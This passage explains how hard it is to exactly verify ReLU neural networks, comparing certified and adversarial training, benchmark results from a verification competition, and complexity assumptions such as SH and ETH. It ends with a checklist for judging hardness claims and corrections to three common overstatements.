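| large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 (0.6%) | 46 seconds |
| fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 (14%) | 3.7 seconds |
| fully connected, certified by another method | 500 | 298 (60%) | 312 seconds |

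Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst error in the allowed region, and minimizes that bound. This favors weights for which the relaxation is tight, and neurons that can't switch between active and inactive within the region make it tighter.

The first two networks have the same architecture. The one with certified training has less than a quarter as many unstable neurons, and the verifier was 39 times faster on it. Verifying the network with 500 neurons took nearly seven times as long as verifying the one with 48,064.

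Verification time doesn't depend only on the number of unstable neurons. The last network and the large convolutional one have similar numbers of them, but their times differ by a factor of nearly seven. Bounds alone ruled out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong labels for the large network and none for the last one.

ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the competition, makes neurons unstable without changing the function. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron max(0, z) is stable and equals z. We can replace it by

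2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

which has the same value but contains two unstable neurons. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen designed ReluSplitter to produce harder versions of existing instances in this general way. The benchmark mixes original and modified networks. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple, which doesn't split, solved 52.

Certified training hasn't removed the need for long searches. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained this way, with 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or 5%. The table shows the results for the four networks trained on CIFAR-10.

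| Largest change per pixel | Network | Correct labels | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained against larger changes have few timeouts but label far fewer images correctly. For changes up to 2/255, the timeouts leave it unclear whether the wide or the standard network is more robust. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network's share of robust images would be 74.6% and the standard network's 72.6%, which reverses their order.

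### Do trained networks resemble the hard ones?

Under SH, every exact verifier must be slow on some networks, but those may not be networks that anyone trains. Finitely many results can't contradict such a lower bound, because a program could store the answers to all 3,373 instances. The bound also allows a verifier that takes 2^(H/1000) steps, which is only 1,024 steps for 10,000 neurons. For the same reasons, one can't use the bound to predict how long a verifier will take on a given network.

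The share of unstable neurons is one measurable difference between hard and trained networks. In the 3-SAT network with one hidden layer, if each clause contains at least two different variables, every neuron except the one for the sum is unstable on the cube, so u = H − 1. In the 2017 measurements, between 0.6% and 14% of neurons were unstable in four of the five trained networks. The fifth, with 60%, was the slowest to verify.

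A network with many unstable neurons can still be quick to verify. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas by a reduction similar to that of Katz and colleagues. The formulas have up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses, so the networks have up to 700 hidden neurons. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 instances within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern SAT solvers, even though the largest have 2^100 possible assignments. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved nothing for the 50 unsatisfiable ones.

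However, the timeouts after certified training show that a leading verifier can fail to finish on ordinary image classifiers, even those trained to be easier to verify. Hardness can also persist under random noise in the weights, but neither Soltanalian's theorem nor the other lower bounds cover typical trained networks. The most direct way to estimate verification time for a trained network is to run a verifier on networks with similar architecture, training and properties.

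### How to check a claim about hardness

Six questions help to establish what a claim about the difficulty of verification actually covers.

1. **Which problem?** The answer depends on which networks and properties are allowed. For example, Bournez and colleagues showed that verification takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete at width 4.
2. **How does the claim measure size?** A running time can be exponential in the number of inputs d and polynomial in the number of neurons H. The length N also depends on whether the file stores the zero weights.
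3. **Which assumption does it need, and is that assumption still open?** P ≠ NP, SH, FPT ≠ W[1] and the k × k Clique Hypothesis are open. ETH and SETH are false.
4. **How much does the reduction enlarge the instance?** With blow-up exponent b, SH excludes 2^(O(H^(1/b − ε))) time. Descriptions of a reduction can leave out part of the size. Bournez and colleagues, for instance, describe the standard reductions from SAT as using one neuron per Boolean variable. That matches the number of inputs, but the hidden layer also needs neurons for the clauses.
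5. **Does it concern every network or typical ones?** A worst-case theorem doesn't give the time for a particular network, and a benchmark doesn't give a bound for all networks.
6. **Is the verification exact?** The lower bounds don't apply to incomplete tools. A complete tool that stops at a time limit hasn't given an exact answer either.

The theorems assume exact numbers, while competition tools mostly use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding. Ladner and colleagues gave full points for a counterexample whose output missed the required condition by at most 10^(−4), but didn't use such a counterexample to overrule another tool's proof. Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect result or lacked a valid counterexample at least once, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once.

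### Three claims and their corrections

The first claim, "verification is NP-hard, so it takes exponential time", does not follow, because NP-hardness excludes only polynomial time, and only if P ≠ NP. Many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, deciding whether a planar graph has a cycle that visits every vertex exactly once is NP-complete, but it can be done in 2^(O(√v)) steps for v vertices.

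Stearns and Hunt introduced the power index to measure such differences, and Brunner and colleagues use it to explain SH. A problem's power index is the smallest number α such that, for every β > α, some algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(n^β) on inputs of length n. SH is the conjecture that satisfiability has power index 1. The planar cycle problem has power index at most ½.

The claim also omits how it measures size and that it concerns the worst case. With a fixed number of inputs and layers, exact verification takes polynomial time. A correct version is:

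If P ≠ NP, no algorithm exactly verifies every ReLU network in polynomial time. If SH is true, then for every ε > 0 no algorithm does so in time 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) times a polynomial in N.

"ETH proves complete verification cannot scale" was wrong even before October 2026. ETH was a conjecture, so it could support only a conditional bound, and its premise is now false. Like the bound from SH, that bound didn't exclude a running time of 2^(H/1000). "Scale" is also too vague to test, since α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for a network with 138 million parameters and failed on others for much smaller ones. One could say instead:

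ETH, which has been refuted, implied that no exact verifier handles all ReLU networks in 2^(o(H)) time. SH, which is still open, implies that none does so in 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) time. Neither bound determines which trained networks a complete verifier can handle.

The third claim, "ETH is false, so exact verification is now feasible", does not follow, because refuting ETH removed an argument for a lower bound without providing a fast algorithm for verification. Verification is still NP-hard, and no known translation into 3-SAT lets the new algorithms speed it up. Even for 3-SAT, the thresholds Majdoddin calculated are far beyond any real formula. The competition took place three months before the refutation, so these algorithms did not contribute to its successes.

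A similar exaggeration appeared in the press. Brunner and colleagues object to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". For verification, the accurate statement is:

The strongest old lower bounds assumed ETH, but its refutation did not provide a faster exact verifier for general ReLU networks. Complete verifiers can handle the same trained networks as before, and under SH they still cannot run in worst-case time 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) times a polynomial in N.
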